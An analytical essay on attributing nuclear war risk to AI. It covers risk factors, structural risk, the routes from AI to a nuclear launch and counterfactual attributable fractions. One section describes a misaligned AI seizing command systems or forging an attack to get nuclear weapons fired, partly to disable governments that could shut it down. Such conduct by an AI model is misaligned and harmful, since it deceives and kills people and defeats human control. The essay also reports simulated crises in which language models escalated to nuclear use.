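# How Much Nuclear War Risk to Attribute to AI: Risk Factors, Counterfactual Shares and Double Counting

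## Direct risks, risk factors and the question of AI's share

Artificial intelligence could make nuclear war more likely without launching a weapon or killing anyone itself. This makes it hard to say how much of the probability of nuclear war is due to AI and how much is due to the territorial disputes, rivalries and arsenals that were there before it. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many deaths smoking causes, because smoking works together with age, diet and genes, but they have data on millions of deaths. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so any figure for AI's share has to rest on judgement about events that have not happened.

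In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, the United States and China are racing to build military AI, and each fears that the other will soon gain a permanent lead. China blockades the island, which it claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, needed for AI development. Both governments rely on software to sort large amounts of intelligence, and both have less time to decide than Kennedy and Khrushchev had in 1962. Leaders on one side wrongly conclude that the other can now find their missile submarines and is about to strike. They order a launch, the other side retaliates, and nuclear weapons kill fifty million people after a series of decisions made entirely by humans.

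The war is invented, but it is based on arguments in the literature. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to become a war, because it would leave less time for decisions, make the balance of power harder to judge and increase fear that the balance was shifting. They also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

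Published work differs on whether a nuclear war that AI helps cause would be an AI catastrophe, a nuclear one, or both. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats nuclear instability as an underrepresented catastrophic risk of AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, describes a very similar scenario, in which AI exposes launch sites and so weakens deterrence, but lists it under "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". The two works differ only in how they classify the risk. This becomes a problem when someone estimates the risk in each category and adds the estimates, because the same war could be counted twice.

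### Two ways to divide the same risk

The usual vocabulary comes from *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential catastrophe. Ord uses the term to mean human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Direct risks are hazards that would themselves cause such a catastrophe, for example an asteroid, an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a takeover by AI. A risk factor raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe caused by something else.

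Ord's standard example of a risk factor is great-power war, a war between the most powerful states. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he imagined a button that would prevent any great-power war in the coming century. He guessed that pressing it would lower total existential risk by about a tenth, because states free of that threat would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A list of hazards has no obvious entry for this contribution. It is spread across the entries for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and can be seen only by considering war separately.

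Brian Tse's EA Global talk *Risks from great power conflicts* (2018) had made the same point using tobacco. Tobacco contributes to deaths from several diseases, including lung cancer, but a table of deaths by disease has no row for it because it is not a disease. Its absence does not mean that it is harmless. A lung cancer death to which tobacco contributed belongs under cancer in that table and under tobacco in a separate table of deaths by risk factor.

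Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, restate Ord's definition and make explicit that something can also be a risk factor by weakening people's ability to respond. For example, a government that has used up attention and goodwill on one emergency has less of both for the next.

Ord and the writers who follow him use the term "risk factor" only for existential catastrophes, but the concept applies to smaller ones too. AI can be a risk factor for a war that kills fifty million people whether or not such a war would threaten humanity's survival, and most of the practical interest in AI's share is probably in wars of that kind.

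### AI belongs on both lists

"Direct risk" and "risk factor" describe routes to a catastrophe, not kinds of technology, so the same thing can be both. For example, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change itself at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. He then gave a separate, very rough guess of between 0.1% and 1% for climate change as a risk factor. The second figure reflects the strain that warming would put on governments already trying to manage other dangers.

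AI is likewise both a direct risk and a risk factor. The third danger in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper is loss of control, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people pursue goals that nobody wanted and people cannot stop them. There, AI is the direct risk. In the Taiwan war scenario, AI is a risk factor and nuclear war is the direct risk. A single race between two countries could increase both risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that AI does not have to be very advanced to be a risk factor. Writing in 2022 about AI that already existed or was under development, they argued that a "cold war dynamic" over AI could by itself raise the chance of armed conflict and draw resources away from other dangers.

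Whether AI is a direct risk or a risk factor therefore depends on the route by which it leads to nuclear war. Finer classifications have the same overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harm that AI systems cause by their own actions, harm that they enable a person to do, and harm that arises from interactions among people, institutions and machines. It cautions that these categories overlap and do not divide the risk into independent parts. The Taiwan case fits the third category best, but if one side had used AI to break into the other's command network, it would fit the second as well. Some routes are hard to classify under any scheme, such as an AI system provoking a nuclear war for its own ends.

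### Structural risk

AI risks can also be classified by how they arise. Much early discussion divided them into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it for a harmful purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Such harm can occur even when the technology works as designed and everyone involved is competent and means well.

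Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation plans depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to move quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this pressure helped turn a crisis into a general war, largely through defensive decisions and without the railways having to malfunction.

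Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If AI helps one state track submarines and missiles that used to be safe, its rival may fear losing that ability, and then even a purely defensive government has a reason to escalate early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no AI systems. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much AI raised the risk, and they left open how plausible the scenario was. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They reply that a government that wrongly believes its weapons are exposed may be just as quick to fire them.

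"Structural risk" describes how harm comes about, while "risk factor" describes AI's place in the causal chain. The terms are easy to confuse because the nuclear example fits both, but some cases fit only one. If an early-warning program mistook a satellite for a missile, the error would be an accident rather than a structural risk, and AI would still be only a risk factor for the war that followed. Competition might also push firms and governments to hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people had permanently lost control. That risk is structural, but AI would be more than a risk factor because the harm would not depend on any other hazard.

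*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and describes structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on almost any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask what proportion of nuclear war risk is due to AI, because a nuclear war either happens or does not, and one can at least try to imagine how likely it would be without AI.

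### Three probabilities, often confused

"The risk of nuclear war" can refer to at least three risks, so anyone estimating AI's share has to specify first which one they mean.

The broadest measure is the probability of any nuclear use, meaning that at least one weapon explodes in an attack, even a single small warhead on a battlefield or at sea. A narrower one is the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons kill at least some stated number of people. That threshold varies between studies, so an estimate means very little without it. The narrowest is the probability of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war. Each event is less likely than the one before, possibly by a wide margin.

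The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population. Maheshwari recalls this example in *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, to convey what is at stake. Such a war would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the survivors rebuilt.

Ord's own estimate depends heavily on the last step. In the same 2020 interview he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. The low second figure reflects what he learned from researchers then working on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities would cause. They did not suggest that it would lead to extinction, and Ord found it hard to see why a place like New Zealand could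 not carry on as an industrial society. He worried mostly that there may be other effects nobody has thought of yet, since the first work on nuclear winter came nearly four decades after the first bombs.

AI's share may differ across the three probabilities. Software that shortens a crisis can affect whether the first weapon goes off, and perhaps how far the exchange then spreads. It is much less clear that such software affects whether survivors in the southern hemisphere could feed themselves and rebuild. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence that AI makes a disaster more likely is not evidence that the disaster would be permanent, and the second claim needs its own argument. An estimate of AI's share of the risk of nuclear use therefore cannot simply be applied to existential catastrophe, or vice versa.

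### Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war

Ord's 2020 estimates are the best-known figures that set AI and nuclear war side by side. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values, although the exact scope of his category is unclear) and at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Both figures are for existential catastrophe, the narrowest of the three probabilities, so reading the second as the chance of nuclear war itself would badly understate the danger.

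Ord presented them as personal judgements that show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird found even this surprisingly confident. He has a point, since Tse reported in his 2018 talk that academics at an Oxford conference had put the risk of extinction through nuclear war this century at 1%. That is ten times Ord's figure, and for a narrower outcome, since extinction is one form of existential catastrophe.

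The estimates are also dated. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord concluded that nuclear risk had gone up, though he gave no new percentage. His reasons were that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war with each other, that the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States had two years left to run, and that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. None of these reasons involved AI. Although Ord had done much to popularise risk factors, he discussed the intensifying race to build AI only under the heading of AI, as a reason to fear that companies would cut corners on safety.

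### What a share is for

One reason people want a figure for AI's share is to compare causes. Ord complained that people worried about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to ease tension between China and the United States, although he thought great-power war contributed far more to total risk than asteroids did. Putting risks and risk factors on one scale makes such comparisons possible.

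Another reason is that a foundation with separate budgets for AI safety and nuclear security has to decide how large each should be and which should pay for, say, research on AI in early-warning systems. Ord warned that the idea of a risk factor can serve as an excuse to fund whatever one already liked, because almost anything that is good for society, including better education, lowers existential risk a little. Even if a factor contributes a lot to risk, an extra dollar spent on it may not reduce that risk much.

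The last reason is responsibility. If AI accounts for part of the danger of nuclear war, this raises the question of what the companies and governments that build it owe to everyone else. The structural view makes that question harder to answer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. They argue that in many of these situations, changing any one actor's behaviour would not change the level of risk much. AI could then account for a large part of the probability of nuclear war even if no single developer could have reduced it much by stopping.

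## How AI could lead to nuclear war, and which list each route belongs on

The hypothetical war over Taiwan combined several ways AI could help cause a nuclear launch. The literature describes at least five. An AI system pursuing its own goals could use nuclear weapons or provoke their use. AI could make an error in a warning system or give leaders bad advice. AI could make hidden weapons easier to find, which would pressure their owner to fire first. A state could attack a rival's AI project. AI could also fill a crisis with false information and leave less time to sort it out. These routes differ in what else has to go wrong and in who decides to launch, and both affect whether AI is a direct risk or a risk factor.

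An older classification sorts nuclear wars by how the first launch happens. The risk analysts Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used it in 2013 to study war between the United States and Russia. A launch is accidental or unauthorised if safeguards fail and weapons are fired without an order from the leadership. It is inadvertent if leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and fire in what they believe is retaliation. It is deliberate if they choose to strike without making that mistake. AI could contribute to any of the three kinds.

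### AI in nuclear command today

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in varying terms to leave any decision to fire nuclear weapons to people. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that a US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and that presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

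But AI is already present in the systems around that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 roundtable in Washington, where more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research discussed the subject. They listed eight possible uses: weapons research, monitoring (including early warning), advice to leaders, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and the direction of forces in an attack. They thought the risk varied greatly, from fairly low for research to potentially extreme for decision support.

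Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, gives some examples in a background paper for the meeting. The US agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning for much of the initial processing, and those images are the basis for much American targeting, nuclear and non-nuclear. US early warning already uses highly automated processing of infrared and radar data.

Long also describes how AI could enter the president's nuclear decision-making in small steps. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, called the Black Book. Someone could put its pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then have the software offer information the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, and finally have it recommend courses of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk. A promise that a human will make the final decision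 doesn't rule out any of these steps. The roundtable report therefore includes, as one policy option, barriers to stop support tools from gradually taking on more sensitive functions without new testing and approval.

### A misaligned AI uses or provokes nuclear weapons

A misaligned AI, which Ord calls unaligned, might use nuclear weapons as a means to an end, such as disabling governments that could shut it down. To get them fired, it could gain control of the weapons by breaking into command systems or because a state had connected it to them. It could also use forged orders or a simulated attack to deceive people into firing them.

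If an AI took control of nuclear weapons and launched them, the launch would count as unauthorised because no leader had ordered it, even though the AI intended it. If the AI instead tricked leaders into believing they were under attack and they launched in response, the launch would count as inadvertent. Governments' promises to keep humans in control offer little protection in either case, because they limit what governments hand over to AI but don't stop an AI from seizing control or faking an attack.

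RAND, an American research organisation, studied this route, along with engineered pathogens and geoengineering, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), The Sociable's account of the study, reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, partly because they judged that a single nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone.

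That conclusion depends mainly on what nuclear weapons can do, so it would hold no matter who fired them. It has little bearing on whether AI could cause a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the study's lead author called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". He treated both as alternatives to AI risk, although his study examined nuclear war as one of the means AI might use.

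On this route AI is a direct risk, because the war is part of the AI system's plan. The war is also a nuclear catastrophe, because nuclear weapons would cause the deaths. An AI that provokes a war between two states is harder to classify, since it needs them to be hostile and ready to fire. This case probably still belongs with the direct risks, because the AI's goal would be the war or something the war makes possible.

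### AI errs in early warning or advice

In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had misread sunlight glinting off cloud tops (World Economic Forum, 2018). The alarm was more dangerous because the Soviet Union was convinced at the time that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack.

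An AI warning system could make the same kind of error. For the error to cause an inadvertent war, leaders would have to believe the alarm, have forces ready to fire at short notice, and fail to discover the mistake in time. If a state had connected the warning system to an automatic launch system, the same error would cause an accidental war. In both cases AI would be a risk factor, because it would have no aim of its own.

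It isn't clear that AI would make such errors more common. Participants at the Washington roundtable thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites might increase the risk of accidental error, but Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated process. He gives no figures. If AI turned out to be more accurate than the systems it replaced, its contribution to the risk of nuclear war by this route would be negative.

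Bad advice is harder to assess than false alarms, because there is no record of leaders consulting AI in a nuclear crisis. Researchers have instead put language models into simulated crises. In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). They played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

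Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described to them in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended.

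Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced the other two cases after GPT-5.2 picked extreme but less severe actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit.

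King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, while a quotation from Payne in the same press release applies it to tactical use. His paper reports both, with tactical use in 95% of games and nuclear threats by both sides in 95%. The count of tactical use appears to include every choice at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher levels are threats to attack cities, not attacks. Some of the games in that count may therefore have involved no nuclear explosion.

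The rules also favoured escalation. Whichever side chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and threats of strategic attack had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the instructions told each model that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne answers the charge that he primed the models by noting that they behaved very differently from one another under identical instructions. The instructions therefore did not determine everything, but they could still have made all three models escalate more. He accepts that he cannot be confident of every finding from only 21 games and that newer versions may behave differently. No humans played the same games for comparison.

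Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English. In its own tests, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

Jensen and colleagues used another method and got a very different result. International relations experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The average was 31% when the models were advising North Korea and about 10% when they were advising the United States.

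These were single questions without an opponent, a score or most of the pressures of Payne's games, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model's willingness to recommend nuclear weapons depends heavily on the situation. It also varies by chance. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and for 24% of the crisis prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The studies are evidence that AI advice could be erratic, but they don't show how often real leaders would follow such advice, whether human advisers would give better advice, or how probable war is.

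### AI makes hidden weapons easier to find

Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant this route when they wrote about threats to a secure second strike. AI would contribute by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors to track submarines and mobile missile launchers. The roundtable participants said that in a crisis, the country being tracked would face a choice between using its weapons and losing them.

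As Rendall and colleagues point out, a mistaken belief that the weapons are exposed could be enough. A report covered in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) argued that a nearly effective tracking system might even be more dangerous than one that already works. A plausible reason is that a state whose forces are about to become vulnerable can still use them but has limited time to do so.

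States can also respond before a crisis begins. Defense One suggested that North Korea might decide it needs more launchers, and that Russia might want weapons that are harder to detect, such as a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo. These weapons would add to the world's arsenals, but they could also reduce the pressure to fire first by restoring each state's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike.

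This route leads to war only if there is a hostile rival, a serious crisis and a belief that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. Human leaders make the decision, and AI is a risk factor. The launch is deliberate if they strike because they expect to lose their forces later, and inadvertent if they mistake the rival's preparations for an attack already under way. The older classification fits this route poorly, because leaders could know that nobody had attacked them and still go to war over a false belief about how well the rival's software worked.

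### A state attacks a rival's AI project

AI could also give a state a reason to start a war. According to AI Frontiers, an AI race might frighten governments more than earlier arms races did because policymakers seem to think the loser would lose everything and might never catch up. In other arms races, a country that is behind can still threaten or deter its rival. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, but its fleet was still a threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700.

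A government that believed this might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres before the rival could gain a decisive lead. If the rival retaliated, either side would probably use nuclear weapons only after a period of conventional fighting, when it was losing or feared a larger attack. The launch would be deliberate. The AI project might have done nothing by then, and might never have produced the advantage the attacker feared.

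For this route to lead to war, the attacker also has to believe that the lead would be decisive, that an attack would prevent it, and that nothing less drastic would work. It must fear losing the race more than it fears retaliation. RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* considers a range of scenarios and concludes that they are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. That conclusion seems right for most cases, although these restraints would be weaker if a government believed that waiting meant permanent defeat.

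AI is a risk factor here even though it provides the motive for the war. The same project could also be a direct risk. If a state attacked because it thought its rival was about to lose control of an AI system, the attack might reduce the chance of an AI takeover while increasing the chance of nuclear war.

### AI spreads false information or shortens the time to decide

AI can also make an existing crisis harder to manage. According to AI Frontiers, fabricated images and recordings have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and helped spread them. In recent war games, China has prepared for battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other sees.

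AI may also shorten warning times. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm that an attack was real and decide how to respond. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut this to less than ten minutes, and says that they rely on AI for guidance and control. The cut may be real, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to AI, because new missile designs and heat-resistant materials also made these weapons possible, and similar ones might exist with older guidance software.

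Delay can be useful in a crisis. The commentary notes that officials proposed many of the most dangerous American options in the first days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and later dropped them. A panellist at the Washington roundtable made a similar point about diplomacy, which moves slowly and with more restraint because it goes through human channels. Governments create some of the pressure to go faster. The US defence department, for example, has adopted an "AI-first" strategy and describes the adoption of military AI as a race.

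False information and haste could lead to nuclear war only if states were already in a crisis and their channels for checking information failed. Leaders would still decide whether to launch. They might start a nuclear war inadvertently, if a fabrication or a rushed assessment convinced them that an attack had begun, or deliberately, if it convinced them that the other side would not negotiate. AI is a risk factor in both cases, but its contribution may be hard to identify afterwards because people also spread rumours and make hasty decisions without it.

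### The objection that humans start nuclear wars

AI Frontiers argues that research on AI and nuclear war concentrates on the wrong danger, because humans will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Its reasons are mainly political: leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, and a democratic leader who proposed doing so would soon be out of office. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, one person has the authority to launch.

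The commentary also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war. AI helps them find and hit moving targets in long conventional campaigns, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions.

Long's paper gives a reason to doubt part of this. The Soviet Union, which had no clear line of succession and little trust between its civilian leaders and its military, built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long thinks that a ruler who refuses to name a successor might want an AI imitation of himself for the same purpose. Both views could be partly right, since a leader may refuse to share the decision while alive and still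 want a machine to retaliate after his death.

AI can help cause a nuclear war even if humans make every launch decision. AI Frontiers argues that AI is making humans more likely to start one, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Similarly, if Petrov had relayed the alarm in 1983 and Soviet leaders had fired, the faulty warning system would have been a cause of the war even though the leaders made the decision.

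For an estimate of risk, it matters only whether an earlier factor made a person's harmful choice more likely. Courts sometimes hold that a free and informed choice breaks the link between an earlier act and the harm, but that rule helps them assign blame. If human decisions cancelled all earlier causes, territorial disputes and great-power rivalry could not cause wars either, because leaders decide how to act on those too.

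The objection is more useful for deciding what kind of risk AI poses. If governments do keep AI away from launch decisions, an AI system is less likely to start a nuclear war by itself, and most of AI's contribution will be as a risk factor.

### Where each route is usually counted

Published lists differ on where these routes belong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put a nuclear first strike resulting from an AI arms race under nuclear weapons, and list AI that escapes human control separately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count nuclear instability among the risks of AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* allows both placements, since it considers military AI both as a possible global catastrophic risk in its own right and as a contributor to others. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about common practice, not a fixed rule.

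| Route | Who decides to launch | Type of launch | AI's role | Usual list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI uses or provokes nuclear weapons | The AI system, or leaders it has deceived | Unauthorised or inadvertent | Direct risk | AI |
| AI errs in early warning or advice | Leaders with false information or bad advice | Usually inadvertent; accidental if launch is automatic; deliberate if only the advice is bad | Risk factor | Nuclear war |
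| AI makes hidden weapons easier to find | Leaders who fear losing their forces | Deliberate, or inadvertent if they think an attack has begun | Risk factor | Nuclear war, sometimes AI |
| A state attacks a rival's AI project | Leaders on either side, probably after conventional fighting | Deliberate | Risk factor | Unsettled: AI, great-power war or nuclear war |
| AI spreads false information or shortens the time to decide | Leaders who are misled or rushed | Inadvertent or deliberate | Risk factor | Nuclear war |

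## How much risk goes away without AI

Classifying a route does not show how much danger it adds. The usual way to measure AI's contribution is to imagine a world without AI, or with less or safer AI, and to estimate how likely nuclear war would be there. AI's counterfactual share is the fraction of the probability of nuclear war that would disappear in this comparison world:

AI's share = (P(war) − P(war in the comparison world)) / P(war)

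P(war) is the probability of nuclear war over a stated period in the world as it is.

Epidemiologists call the same quantity the attributable fraction, and they use it even for risk factors that do not kill anyone directly. For example, *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease* estimates it for poor growth in young children. The children die of diarrhoea, lung infections, malaria or measles, and the fraction is the share of those deaths that normal growth would have prevented, partly by strengthening the children's immune systems. AI is likewise an indirect cause in most of the routes to nuclear war.

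### A worked example

In this example, two nuclear-armed rivals may or may not be in an AI race, and may or may not have a territorial dispute. The table gives invented figures for the chance of nuclear war between them in each of the four cases, over the same period.

| | No territorial dispute | Territorial dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI race | 2% | 6% |
| AI race | 3% | 12% |

Suppose the rivals have both the race and the dispute, so the chance of war is 12%. Without the race, it would be 6%, so the race accounts for (12 − 6) / 12, or half, of the risk. If AI affects the risk only through the race, AI's share is also half. Removing the dispute instead would cut the risk from 12% to 3%, which makes the dispute's share three quarters. The race's and dispute's shares add up to 125%, so they can't be parts of a single total.

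Imagine 100 futures that all start from the present situation. Nuclear war happens in 12 of them, and would happen in only 6 without the AI race. AI's share of the risk is then half, but this does not mean that AI supplies half the causes of any particular war. Even afterwards, it might be impossible to tell which of the 12 wars depended on the race. Health researchers face the same limit with aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce on crops and that raises the risk of liver cancer. According to *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden*, nobody can say that aflatoxin caused a specific case, but researchers can still estimate the proportion of cases that it accounts for.

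The importance of AI's share also depends on the total risk. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* (Webster, 2022) estimates how much smoking and body weight contribute to 226 diseases, and notes that a proportion is important only if the disease is common enough. Similarly, if removing AI halved the risk of nuclear war, a 12% risk would fall by six percentage points, but a 0.2% risk would fall by only a tenth of a point.

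Ord measures a risk factor by how many percentage points of existential risk would go away without it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he put total existential risk over the century at about one in six. If a tenth of that would go away without great-power war, then it contributes about one in sixty, or between one and two percentage points. He said that one can do the same for anything by asking what would happen if it weren't there.

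Ord's imaginary button sets the chance of great-power war to zero, but some factors can't sensibly be set to zero. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* gives the examples of body weight and cholesterol, which nobody can live without. The general measure is therefore the risk at the factor's present level minus the risk at the lowest level the factor could reach.

### What counts as a world without AI

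The lowest achievable level of AI is not obvious. The table below adds more invented figures to the example. It drops the assumption that AI affects the risk only through the race and keeps the actual chance of war at 12%.

| Comparison world | What is different | Chance of nuclear war | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody has AI, in the armed forces or anywhere else | 5% | 58% |
| AI without a race | AI keeps improving, but the rivals don't compete for a lead | 6% | 50% |
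| AI frozen at today's level | Progress stops, but armed forces go on deploying existing systems | 8% | 33% |
| AI with safeguards | The race continues, but both sides keep AI out of early warning and advice to leaders | 9% | 25% |

Two people who put AI's share at 58% and 25% could therefore agree on every fact about the world, but be comparing it with different worlds without AI. A figure for AI's share is almost meaningless without a specified comparison world.

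A world without AI is probably the hardest counterfactual to imagine, because so much else would change. For instance, Taiwan's chip factories would be less valuable, and the dispute over the island might be a little less dangerous, although China's claim is much older than the chip industry. The standard calculation assumes that removing one risk factor leaves the others unchanged. If AI has made the territorial dispute worse, the calculation leaves out that part of AI's effect, and it seems better to include it.

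The share also depends on what counts as AI. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) notes that a broader definition of a risk factor generally produces a larger share. In its extreme example, a researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report a share of 100%, but nobody would learn anything about what causes the disease. Similarly, if "AI" included all military computing, the comparison world would lack most of today's missile guidance and warning systems. AI's share could then be very high, but we would learn little about the machine learning systems that governments are now deciding whether to adopt.

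Levine mainly objects that the effect of removing a factor depends on the method. The effect on deaths would be very different if obesity became rare through better diet and exercise than if it became rare through liposuction, gene therapy or some catastrophe. A single figure for the deaths due to obesity need not match any of these effects. The same problem arises with AI. Two governments that froze AI through a treaty with inspections would have to cooperate closely, and that cooperation might make war less likely for reasons that have little to do with AI. If one government instead bombed the other's data centres to stop its progress, the attack could start a war.

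She concludes that a share meaningfully measures preventable risk only if one can name an intervention that would achieve the reduction without changing other risk factors. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that AI accounts for half the risk of nuclear war if it names no such intervention. But her requirement seems too strict for assigning responsibility, because one can reasonably ask how likely war would be if companies and governments had acted differently, even if nobody can undo what they did.

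Health researchers handle the problem by naming the standard they use. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists four:

- The theoretical minimum is the exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could reach it.
- The plausible minimum is imaginable, but not necessarily likely or feasible soon.
- The feasible minimum is a level that some population has already reached.
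- The cost-effective minimum also takes account of what the reduction would cost.

For diarrhoea, the study used the plausible minimum, in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water and keeps it clean afterwards, washes their hands with soap, and lives in a community where more than three quarters of people have basic sanitation. Many people live in conditions far from these, but readers can at least see what the estimate assumes.

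AI without a race would probably count as a plausible minimum. A feasible minimum is harder to set, because there is no second world that has managed AI better to compare ours with. The closest evidence may be how states have handled other military technologies, though it is debatable how much that shows about AI.

### The part that policy could avoid

Even a perfect estimate of AI's share of the risk would not show how much of that risk people could still remove. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* distinguishes attributable burden, the disease people would not have now if their past exposure had been different, from avoidable burden, the future disease they could prevent by changing their exposure today.

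The share of harm attributable to a cause can be much larger than the share that is avoidable. Popova, Patra and Rehm (2009) estimated in *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* that tobacco accounted for 1,408,252 days of acute hospital care in Canada in 2002, or 6.6% of the total. In their model, a 10% price increase, counselling, nicotine replacement and advice from doctors would together save 33,307 days, about 2.4% of the days due to tobacco.

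Policy may be able to do more than this, since the study covered only four measures and many others exist. But the estimate may be too high for those four, because it assumes that they would take effect at once. In the figures that the study used, men who had quit smoking still had almost seven times the lung cancer risk of men who had never smoked, compared with 13 times for current smokers.

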